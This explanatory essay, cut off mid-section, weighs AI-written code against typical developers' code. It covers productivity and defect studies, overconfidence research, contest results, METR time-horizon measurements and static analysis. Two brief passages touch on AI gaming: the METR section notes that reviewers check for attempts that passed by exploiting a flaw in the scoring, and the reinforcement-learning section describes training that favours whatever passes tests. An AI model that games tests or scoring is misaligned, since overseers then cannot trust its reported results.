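# AI-written code compared with typical developers' code, and why programmers overrate their own skill

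## What "better code" and "overrating oneself" mean

Until a few years ago, people typed source code, the written instructions that computers run on, almost entirely by hand. Large language models, AI systems that generate text a fragment at a time, were writing about half of all code by July 2026, according to *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026). Programmers disagree sharply about whether that code is better or worse than what people would have written. Some who think it is better also claim that programmers who deny this overrate their own work.

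Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a model writes better code than 60% of working programmers. The other 40% can truthfully say they write better code than the model, so saying it doesn't show that they overrate themselves. Programmers could also greatly overrate themselves and still write better code than the model.

### Who makes the two claims

Thomas Ptacek, a developer who has shipped software since the mid-1990s, made an early case for AI-written code in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025). He argued that most code on most projects is tedious, that models don't tire of writing it, and that they raise the minimum quality of code even if they lower the maximum. He rated the model's minimum quality above his own because its code was more thorough. But he also edited nearly everything it produced before using it, so his claim is narrower than later slogans.

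The slogans went much further. In posts from January 2026 collected by rob137 (2026), the developer Nader Dabit predicted that within six months AI's code would be of "higher quality than 99.9% of human-created code". G Fodor agreed, adding that the average programmer "vastly overestimates their ability to avoid stupid mistakes". A month later, in *We mourn our craft*, Lawson (2026) told fellow programmers, with regret, that the tools already write better code than they do. Several readers replied that this was untrue of them. One argued that if models were better programmers, people wouldn't need to inspect their output so closely. That is weak evidence, since careful teams inspect good colleagues' work too.

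In *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett (2026) takes a sceptical view, citing the software engineer Fred Brooks's estimate that coding takes up about a sixth of the time spent on a software task. If so, cutting coding time to zero would raise output by only a fifth. Bennett also cites industry reports in which teams that adopt AI deliver less reliably. In one, from the software-delivery company CircleCI, the success rate for merging changes into a project's main version fell to 70.8%, against a recommended 90%. Bennett also argues that developers judge their own productivity badly, so their reports of what AI has done for them deserve little trust.

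Most of this concerns the delivery of software, while Ptacek's case mostly concerns the writing of code, so both could be right. A study of more than 700 firms, summarised in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), fits Bennett's main point but doesn't show that AI's code is worse line for line. *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* (Angel, 2026) accepts both positions. If a human's changes cause a defect 10% of the time and an AI's only 5%, but the AI submits ten times as many changes per month, the project gets five times as many defects per month from the AI as it would from the human.

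Some programmers also dispute the quality claim directly. An engineer in Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* went back to writing code mostly by hand, arguing that only the person who wrote the code properly understands it.

### How a language model writes code

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text that includes public source code. To write a program, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Early coding assistants did this inside the programmer's editor. The programmer typed the start of a line, and the tool proposed the rest. Chat programs later produced whole functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) from a description in English. The programmer pasted the result into a project to see whether it worked.

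An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. In Willison's description, the loop prompts the model and runs a tool whenever the model's output calls for one. Say a user asks for a button that exports a report as a spreadsheet. The agent searches the project for the code behind the report, edits the relevant files and runs the project's tests. If the model has used a function that doesn't exist, the loop adds the resulting error message to the model's input, and the model produces a new version. Dash (2026) explains that by 2026, users of such tools mostly described the result they wanted and checked that it worked, while the tools wrote nearly all of the code.

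Ptacek thinks this loop has more or less solved the problem of invented functions. It probably has, because calling a function that doesn't exist causes an error, but a misunderstanding of what the user wanted may not. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) contrasts language models with compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form the machine can run. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of what the programmer wrote, but a language model comes with no such guarantee. Ptacek answers that the output is still ordinary code, which a person can read. That is true, but a lot then depends on how well someone checks the code.

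### How programmers check code

A test is a small program that runs a piece of code on an input with a known answer and reports a failure if the result differs. A calculator might have one test that 2 + 2 gives 4 and another that dividing by zero produces a message instead of a crash. Large projects keep thousands of tests and rerun many of them after every change to check that it hasn't broken code that used to work.

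Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Bennett describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites. The team carried over the original's tests feature by feature, but missed one for middleware, code that runs before a page loads and often decides who may see it. That test checks that middleware fails safely when a part it needs is missing. Other tests already touched the middleware, so it looked "covered". A security researcher found the gap after the release.

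Static analysis checks code without running it, much as a spell-checker checks prose, and flags likely faults and poor style. It often raises false alarms and often misses real problems, as the software company Qt points out about security findings in particular.

The human check usually happens at a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. In code review, other programmers read the change and may ask for corrections before somebody with the authority to do so merges it. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, that person is a maintainer. If a merged change turns out badly, the team can revert (withdraw) it. Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, lists well-known psychological limits on reviewers, who tend to miss bugs they aren't looking for and get tired from staying alert. Some teams do without routine review. Luu, in *Agentic test processes,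 LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, recalls a chip company that didn't review code by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, with about as many test engineers as designers and some 1,000 machines running tests around the clock.

### Ten lines that pass every test

Code quality includes at least functional correctness, security, efficiency, readability and maintainability. A short Python function can be correct, as far as its tests show, but insecure, slow, and hard to read and maintain.

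```python
def f(db, name):
    q = "SELECT price FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    rows = db.execute(q).fetchall()
    t = 0
    for i in range(len(rows)):
        s = 0
        for j in range(i + 1):
            s = s + rows[j][0]
        t = s
    return round(t * 1.2, 2)
```

The function looks up a customer's orders in a database, totals the prices and adds 20% tax. Suppose there are three tests: it should return 0 for a customer with no orders, 48 for one with a single order of 40, and 18 for one with orders of 10 and 5. It passes all three, so it gets a perfect score on functional correctness (whether code does what was asked).

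Then a customer called O'Brien places an order, and the program stops with an error. The second line builds a database query by putting the name between two quotation marks, and the apostrophe in O'Brien closes the quotation early. The function was incorrect all along, but nobody had tested it with a name containing an apostrophe. The same line is also a security hole. Anyone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the condition true for every order and gets the total for all customers.

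Efficiency is the time and memory that code uses. The two loops restart the sum for each order, so 10,000 orders take about 50 million additions where 10,000 would do. A test with two orders won't reveal this. Readability is poor because a newcomer can't tell what names like `f`, `q` and `t` mean. Maintainability is how easily other people can understand and change the code later, and the bare 1.2 in the last line makes this harder. When the tax rate changes, somebody has to work out that this number is the tax rate, then find every other function that repeats it. Shortcomings like that, which make later changes slower or riskier, are called technical debt.

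A competent reviewer could fix all of this in a few minutes, but the fixed version would get the same score on the three tests. A study that counts only passed tests therefore wouldn't measure the improvement.

Some of these properties are also easier to measure than others. A researcher can run code to see whether it works and how long it takes. For maintainability, studies often use proxies such as the number of lines or a complexity score, but Qt notes that decades of research have failed to validate most of these as predictors of how hard code is to maintain. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, on John D. Cook's blog, observes that teams don't agree on what high-quality code is either. Researchers can avoid the proxies by asking maintainers to judge a change without telling them who wrote it. AI-written code can also be good in one respect and poor in another. Lawson, who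 thinks the tools write better code than people do, concedes that Anthropic's model Claude produces a lot of duplicate, verbose code that is hard for the next agent to work on.

### Three errors about one exam score

"Overrating oneself" can also mean more than one thing. Moore and Healy showed in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors.

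A programmer, Ana, takes a 20-question exam with 100 colleagues. She answers 11 questions correctly and outscores 40 of them. Before seeing the results, she guesses that she got 14 right. This is overestimation, thinking one performed better than one did. She also guesses that she beat 70 colleagues, which is overplacement, ranking oneself too high relative to others. Finally, she says she is 90% sure that her score is between 13 and 15. One miss would be weak evidence of a problem, but if her 90% ranges were wrong half the time over many exams, that would be overprecision, being too sure that one's estimates are right. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges contained the correct answer less than half the time.

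Ana could make one of these errors and the reverse of another. After a very hard exam, she might guess that she scored 14 when she scored 11, and still assume that nearly everyone else did better. Moore and Healy found that people usually overestimate their scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, and do the opposite on easy tasks. They attribute this to people having imperfect information about their own performance and even less about anyone else's.

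"Programmers are overconfident" can mean several things, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. Fodor's remark about stupid mistakes is a claim of overestimation. Surveys in which programmers compare themselves with their peers, like those by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, provide evidence about overplacement.

Someone who denies that AI writes better code is also making a comparison, but with a model instead of colleagues. Ana could judge her own work perfectly and still be wrong if she bases her view of the model on a tool she stopped using two years ago. Ptacek complained about this in 2025, when a sceptic's knowledge could already be out of date after six months. This error would look like vanity to others, but it would need a different remedy.

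### Better than which human?

Boykis contrasts code by people who have spent years working towards mastery with "the code the rest of us write". A model's code could easily fall between the two in quality. The first claim is about the typical developer, a working professional near the middle of the measured skill range, but many studies compare AI with other groups. Students are still learning, so beating them is a low bar. Contest winners are very good at short, exactly specified puzzles, but that skill is little evidence of whether their code is easy to change three years later. Maintainers know their project's history and unwritten rules, which gives them an advantage over any newcomer, human or AI.

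A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how unrepresentative a comparison group can be. It studied 16 experienced developers working on mature projects where they had an average of five years of prior experience, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The effect of AI on such developers is a poor guide to its effect on a median professional facing unfamiliar code.

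Judgments of code also depend on the evaluator's own standard. Luu looked into why some programmers rave about model-written tests while others find them nearly worthless, and found that the enthusiasts had done essentially no testing before. The compiler engineer Em Chu, who was used to a higher standard, described the models' tests as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Both groups may be right about what they saw, because each was comparing the tests with its own habits.

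The comparison also depends on how many attempts each side gets. Human code in a finished project has usually been tested, reviewed and corrected, so comparing it with a model's first answer favors the human. Ptacek was making this point when he told programmers to stop kidding themselves about their first drafts. Conversely, an agent that may run the tests and try again has an advantage over a person writing an exam answer on paper. The companies that build the models don't rely on first drafts either. Willison quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as wanting a higher bar for Claude's production code than for a human's, enforced by automated tests, reviews and clean-up. Rohan Varma, who leads work on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, told The Wall Street Journal (2026) that anyone who assumes AI's code will work out of the box will probably be disappointed.

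Figures about AI alone can't show whether its code is better than a typical developer's. Constantin reports that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that their code remained stuck at a 56% pass rate on security. That rate is poor for software that handles money or medical records. Whether it is worse than a typical developer's depends on how often typical developers would pass the same checks, and on whether they also had to submit a first draft.

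## How good typical human-written code is

Researchers have studied programmers since the 1960s, but they have mostly measured how long programmers take, and less often how good the finished code is. Their subjects were seldom representative of the profession.

### The 28-to-1 programmer

A famous claim about programmers is that the fastest are 28 times as fast as the slowest. It comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which was designed to test whether people debug (find and fix faults) faster when they work directly at a terminal, or "online", than when they hand in each job and wait two hours for the result, or "offline". Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. One, called Algebra, evaluated equations that a user typed in, and the other found the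 only path through a maze. Each person debugged one program online and the other offline.

Programmers debugged faster online, but the differences between individuals were more striking. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of about 28 to 1. Although all the finished programs passed the same tests, the maze programs' running times ranged from 0.6 to 8 seconds.

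Dickey pointed out in *Programmer Variability* (1981) that the two programmers behind the 28:1 figure worked under different conditions. One took 170 hours working offline in machine language, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, while the other took 6 hours working online in a high-level language, which spares the programmer much of that detail. After allowing for such differences, including familiarity with the online system, Dickey attributed a range of only about 5:1 to the programmers themselves.

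Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made a milder correction, to 14:1 when comparing only people who had worked under the same conditions, and to 9.5:1 after also leaving out those who used low-level code. Both ratios mostly reflect one very slow person in a group of six.

Comparing the slowest person with the fastest is a poor method, because the ratio tends to grow as more people take part. Prechelt instead compared the median times of the slower and faster halves of each group, for 61 tasks from controlled experiments with 614 participants in all. The slower half usually took less than twice as long as the faster half, though the gap was often wider when people had to write whole programs. He also cites a field study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations, where the ratio was 1.9.

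McConnell defends the larger number in *What Does 10x Mean?*, where he calls a tenfold difference in productivity and quality one of the most replicated results in the field. Much of this disagreement is about whom to compare. The textbook chapter *Research* describes data, which Prechelt also analysed, where the ratio of best to worst is 105:1, or 17:1 among people using the same language. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) shows that the 17:1 ratio shrinks when the comparison leaves out the extremes. Someone at the 75th percentile is 2.55 times as productive as someone at the 25th, and someone at the 90th is 3.7 times as productive as the median programmer. If that last figure is about right, a model could be clearly more productive than the typical developer and still be well behind the top tenth.

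### The same programmer on ten programs

When a study times each person only once, a slow result could come from a slow programmer or from a good one who got stuck that day. Nichols (2020) separated these two causes in *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*. He works at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that taught a course called the Personal Software Process (PSP). People on the course write a series of small programs and log their time and mistakes.

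To see how the separation works, suppose three programmers each write four programs, and the group averages 100 minutes on each program.

| Minutes taken | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Carl | 80 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dina | 120 | 120 | 100 | 140 | 120 |

Over all four programs, Dina takes 1.5 times as long as Bea. A researcher who used only program 4 would report that she takes 2.3 times as long. One who used only program 3 would find no difference, and one who used only program 1 would find that Carl is the fastest.

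The twelve times average 100 minutes, and their squared differences from that average add up to 6,400. If each programmer always took their own average time, which is 80 minutes for Bea, 100 for Carl and 120 for Dina, the total would be 3,200. Lasting differences between the three programmers therefore account for half of the variation, and the other half is within each programmer's own times.

SEI's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, which summarises the study, reports that the real data split in about the same way. The study covers 494 people who took the course between 2000 and 2006 and wrote all ten programs in C. On a single program, the slowest person could take 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten, half of the group fell within a factor of two of each other. When Nichols ranked everyone from 1 to 494 on each program, a person's best and worst ranks were 249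 places apart on average. Even people who ranked in the top 5% overall could be placed with confidence only in the top 20%.

The half of the variation that lies within each person probably isn't all luck. Many of the exercises involved statistical calculations, so some may have suited a person's background better than others. An experiment that compares a model with a few people on one task will therefore partly measure how well the task suits those people.

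These results are also about speed. Sackman and his colleagues timed each programmer until the program handled a standard set of inputs without errors, and the PSP students also had to pass all the required tests. Someone who took twice as long may have written equally good or better code.

### Mistakes per thousand lines

The PSP course also produced the best-known figures on how many mistakes programmers make. *Are You a Superprogrammer?* (2015) reports them for 810 developers who wrote about 8,000 programs. They introduced an average of 120.8 defects per 1,000 lines of code, or about one every eight lines. The figure was 61.8 for the best quarter of developers, 28.9 for the best tenth and 11.2 for the best 1%. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Projecting Defects* gives a typical range of 50 to 250 for experienced engineers.

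One mistake every eight lines is less alarming than it sounds, because the count includes everything that needs correcting, even a wrong comment (a note in the code for human readers), and starts before the programmer has checked anything. *An Analysis of Code Defect Injection and Removal in PSP* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2012) classifies the mistakes that 80 engineers logged on a later version of the course. On average, about 40% of the defects that an engineer introduced while coding were syntax errors, such as typos and wrong punctuation. Another 26% were faults in things like logic, loops or calculations. The engineers caught 62% of their coding defects by reviewing their own code and 17% when they compiled it. The other 21% remained until testing, where removing a defect took about seven times as much effort as in review.

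Software that reaches users has even fewer defects. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, puts the typical rate in delivered software at about 7.5 defects per 1,000 lines for organisations at the lowest level of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how disciplined a software process is. At the highest level, the rate is about 1. The comparison with the course data is rough because the software is different, but the course data's 120.8 is about 16 times 7.5, which suggests how much it matters whether a comparison uses first drafts or finished code.

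All such counts include only the defects that somebody detected. Derek Jones raised this weakness in a mailing-list exchange with Thomas (2021), remarking that he could write programs with zero defects per 1,000 lines just by putting no effort into looking for them. This is a serious problem for the figures on the best developers, since careless record-keeping looks the same as excellent code. For example, Vallespir and Nichols had to drop from their data two engineers who had logged no defects in three programs. The average is less affected than the top 1%, but it is probably too low as well.

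A count of defects also doesn't show how often software will fail. Thomas recalled an analysis of logs from IBM mainframes, probably from the 1980s, in which many defects showed up only once in tens of thousands of hours of use. Ten such defects may matter less to a user than one on the login page.

### What programmers leave out

*Research* summarises several studies of working software that point to a more specific weakness, which is that programmers neglect the cases where something goes wrong. One study traced the causes of about 200 failures in large distributed systems, which run across many computers. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had correctly signalled a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle it was wrong. Simple tests of that code could have exposed the fault in 58% of cases. Another study, of programs written in Java, found that about a fifth of the blocks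 written to catch an error do nothing when they catch one.

Many programmers also test less than they think. Researchers monitored 2,443 software engineers over two and a half years and found that half of them did no testing. The engineers spent about a quarter of their time on tests but believed they spent half. The monitoring ran inside their code editors, so it may have missed tests they ran elsewhere. Even so, a model that writes a few ordinary tests for each change would test more than many of these engineers appeared to.

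Security precautions are also easy to leave out, because a program works without them. For example, a website should keep only a scrambled version of each password that is very hard to reverse, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. In laboratory experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked computer science students to write code that stores users' passwords. Of the students who weren't explicitly told to store them securely, none did, though many said they would have for a company.

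The researchers then gave the task to 43 freelancers hired online, who also generally failed to store passwords securely unless the client asked for it. In a later experiment, 36 developers employed by German companies outperformed both the students and the freelancers, but an explicit request for security still made a significant difference.

The students' excuse was partly right, since company developers did do better. But for comparisons with AI, the effect of asking for security matters more. If only the model or only the humans are told to consider security, the result will reflect that difference in instructions more than which of them writes safer code.

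### The missing median

None of these groups represents the typical developer well. Sackman and his colleagues admitted in 1968 that there was no accepted way to classify programmers or choose a "typical" programming problem. Most of the people in Prechelt's data were computer science students. He suspected that working programmers vary more, because many have no formal training in computer science.

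The PSP data come closer, since most of the 494 people in Nichols's study worked in industry. But half of them had less than a year's experience, and the participants were taking a course that teaches careful work, which may attract (or be required of) an unusual group. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, also warn that the exercises don't represent all real programming. Each was small enough to finish in an afternoon. Developers on real projects spend much of their time working out what other people's code does, which the course didn't test.

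The figure of 120.8 defects is an average, which a few very error-prone developers can pull up. The median developer in that group may well have made fewer, perhaps 60 to 120 per 1,000 lines, though that is a guess from the shape of the figures. A test of 104 professional Java developers gives a better view of the range of skill among people in the job, but it doesn't count the defects in their everyday work.

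Most of the evidence is also old. Sackman's team ran its main experiment in 1966, and the newest PSP data are from January 2010. Vallespir and Nichols note that editors now check code interactively. Many of the typos that made up much of the old defect counts would now be fixed within seconds, so the figure of 120.8 is probably too high for a developer with modern tools. There is less reason to think programmers have become better at handling errors or remembering precautions that nobody asked for.

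None of these defect counts is from 2025 or 2026, and a new one would be hard to interpret because models now write so much code that developers who work without them are no longer typical, and code written with a model's help isn't a purely human baseline. The most useful recent evidence comes from a test in which maintainers re-reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already merged and rejected some of them.

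## Programming contests and timed tasks set to both humans and AI

In a programming contest, humans and models can attempt the same problems under similar rules, and a computer scores both. This avoids having to compare a new model with defect counts from twenty years ago. But contestants, especially finalists, are far better at this kind of problem than the typical developer.

### How contests score a program

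Most contest problems specify exactly what a program must do. For example, a program might have two seconds to read a map of up to 200,000 towns and the roads between them and print the length of the shortest route between two towns. The contest's computer runs each submission on hidden tests, and a submission usually counts only if it passes all of them. Trying every route would work on a map of ten towns but take far too long on a large one, so the tests check efficiency as well as correctness.

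At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the best-known contest for university teams, the team that solves the most problems wins. Ties go to the team with the lowest total time. Each solved problem adds the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the correct submission, plus 20 for every earlier wrong submission on that problem. A team that solved one problem at 30 minutes with no wrong submissions, and another at 100 minutes after two wrong submissions, would have a total of 170 minutes.

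Codeforces, a website that runs frequent contests, gives each regular entrant a rating that works much like a chess rating. If two people's ratings differ by *d* points, the chance that the higher-rated one places above the other is about 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. Entrants gain points when they place higher than their ratings predicted and lose points when they place lower. The rating therefore compares entrants only with each other, and most professional developers never enter Codeforces contests.

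Even within Codeforces, a percentile depends a lot on who is in the comparison. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates how AlphaCode, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, would have placed in ten contests. On average, 54.3% of entrants did better, putting AlphaCode slightly below the middle, though the share ranged from 21% in its best contest to 74% in its worst. *Programming Is Hard* (2022) reports that AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. This ranking is probably higher than its average contest placing because frequent entrants, who tend to be stronger, make up a larger share of the entrants in any one contest than of all active users.

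### From the middle of the field to first place

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. It had the same problems and five-hour limit as the students and submitted its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* reports that the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 in a total time of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams.

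OpenAI's perfect score took two models. Willison reports that GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the last and hardest, so GPT-5 alone only equalled the best student team's count. The models could run their code but had no internet access. They ran in data centres, while each team of three students shares one computer. This difference in computing power matters when comparing their efficiency, but not when judging whether their answers were correct.

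The Japanese contest site AtCoder also runs "heuristic" contests, which replace short puzzles with one long optimisation problem. A contestant might have to plan routes for 50 delivery vans, with more points for shorter routes. Nobody knows the best answer, so a contestant tries a method, looks at the score and spends hours improving it. This is closer to some real engineering work than an ICPC problem, because much of the skill is in deciding what to try next.

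Humans stayed ahead for longer in these contests. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat a custom OpenAI model by about 9.5% after ten hours at AtCoder's 2025 World Tour Finals. The model came second, ahead of the other 11 human finalists. Before the next finals, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI beat all 804 human participants in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, using $1,300 of computing.

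The heuristic final in July 2026 gave contestants a single problem over two days and let them resubmit as often as every five minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to suit humans, but OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The next day the system also won the algorithm division, where problems have exact solutions. It solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

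OpenAI sponsored the event, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Sponsorship is unlikely to explain such a large win, because scoring was automatic and the heuristic problem was chosen to help the humans. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to any human who beat the AI and came first, so the finalists had good reason to try.

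A model that beats these finalists would almost certainly beat a typical developer at the same problems by a wide margin. Few working programmers could solve even one problem in the algorithm final.

### Can a model write better code than it learned from?

Even if most public code is mediocre, a model that only imitates it can write better than mediocre code, contrary to what sceptics often argue. Suppose writing a certain program involves ten decisions, and 90% of programmers get each one right, with different people getting different decisions wrong. A programmer then gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. A model that made the most common choice at every step would get all ten right every time.

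Real models are more complicated than that, but scattered mistakes probably do cancel out to some extent. Mistakes that most programmers share don't cancel out. If most programmers store passwords insecurely unless somebody asks them not to, a model that imitates them will do the same. So the sceptics' argument has some force for widespread bad habits.

AI developers can also generate many programs and keep only the good ones. For each contest problem, AlphaCode produced a huge number of candidates, threw out those that failed the sample tests in the problem statement and submitted at most ten of the rest. Most candidates could be poor as long as a few were correct and the sample tests helped to find them. The method still had clear limits in 2022, when *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* cited solve rates of about 20% on introductory problems and 8% on competition-level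 ones.

Newer models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which builds this selection into the model itself. Suppose a model attempts a problem 200 times and passes the tests in 10 of them. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in those 10 attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the other 190. On the next round it might pass 20 times, which gives it more successes to learn from. Over many problems, this pushes the model towards whatever passes the tests, even if few programmers would have written it. The model must succeed occasionally at the start, because 200 failures give it no successes to learn from.

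The AtCoder results refute the strong form of the argument, because a system limited to average code couldn't have solved two problems that 12 of the world's best contest programmers failed to solve. But reinforcement learning should work best in contests, where a program can check whether an answer is good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

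Training that rewarded only passed tests would also encourage code like the ten-line function that totals a customer's orders but contains a security hole. Developers can reward other qualities too, but they need a reliable way to measure a quality like readability before they can reward it.

### How METR measures time horizons

Contest problems are a narrow kind of programming. METR, the evaluation organisation, uses tasks closer to a developer's job, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its measure, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR works it out in four steps:

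1. It assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar ones.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
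3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a four-hour horizon and *b* equal to 1, it gives these results:

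| Human time for the task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is only one hour. Anyone who needs reliable results should therefore pay more attention to the shorter figure.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans four hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

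Humans also fail some of the tasks used to measure models' time horizons at a 50% success rate, but METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for those failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### A working week, give or take

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in 2025. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR then added much longer tasks and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length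 is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months since 2019.

The trend is more certain than the current level. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. The new suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

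A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

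METR's professionals are closer to the typical developer than contest finalists are, but they are probably still above average. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Even a 17-hour horizon would mean that a model succeeds about half the time on jobs that take these professionals two days. On clearly specified jobs in unfamiliar code, the best current models are probably at least as good as a typical developer at producing working code, and much faster.

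### Work that comes without a specification

Developers seldom get jobs as clearly defined as contest problems or timed tasks. For example, a developer asked to speed up a checkout page has to find out which part is slow, whether the payments team is about to replace it, and how much extra complexity a small gain would justify. METR deliberately leaves most of this work out of its tasks to be fair to people and models that start with no background. It therefore compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, and cautions that someone who already knows the project would be quicker.

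Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes a very large difference. He compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal OpenAI and Google data on the work their staff give to models. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, the in-house horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

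Some of that gap may come from the human times, since a task counts as shorter when its length is based on how long it would take an employee who knows the project, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 30. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easy to check. These are research companies, so their employees' requests may be harder to specify than a typical developer's, and the gap could be smaller in ordinary software work.

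No one grades how readable the code is in programming contests, time-horizon measurements, or SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests on models' fixes to real open-source projects. Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm.

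## Static analysis of matched human and AI code samples

Static analysers can inspect code that has no tests, and they are fast enough to cover hundreds of thousands of functions. Several research teams have therefore had models write functions from the descriptions of existing human-written ones, then run the same analysers on both versions. The analysers find some faults that coding contests ignore, such as unused inputs and leftover debugging code, but they also raise some false alarms.

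### From one warning to six types of defect

Take a short Python function that adds up the prices in a shopping basket:

```python
def total_price(prices, discount):
    return sum(prices)
```

Pylint, a popular analyser for Python, converts source code into a tree that represents its structure and applies several hundred rules to it. One rule reports `unused-argument` when a function never uses one of its parameters (its named inputs), such as `discount` in a pricing function. If customers were supposed to get a discount, this is a bug that overcharges them. But the code is fine if the function prices gift cards, which the shop never discounts, and takes `discount` only because the shop's software passes it to every pricing function. Pylint can't tell which case applies, because the function doesn't show whether customers should get a discount.

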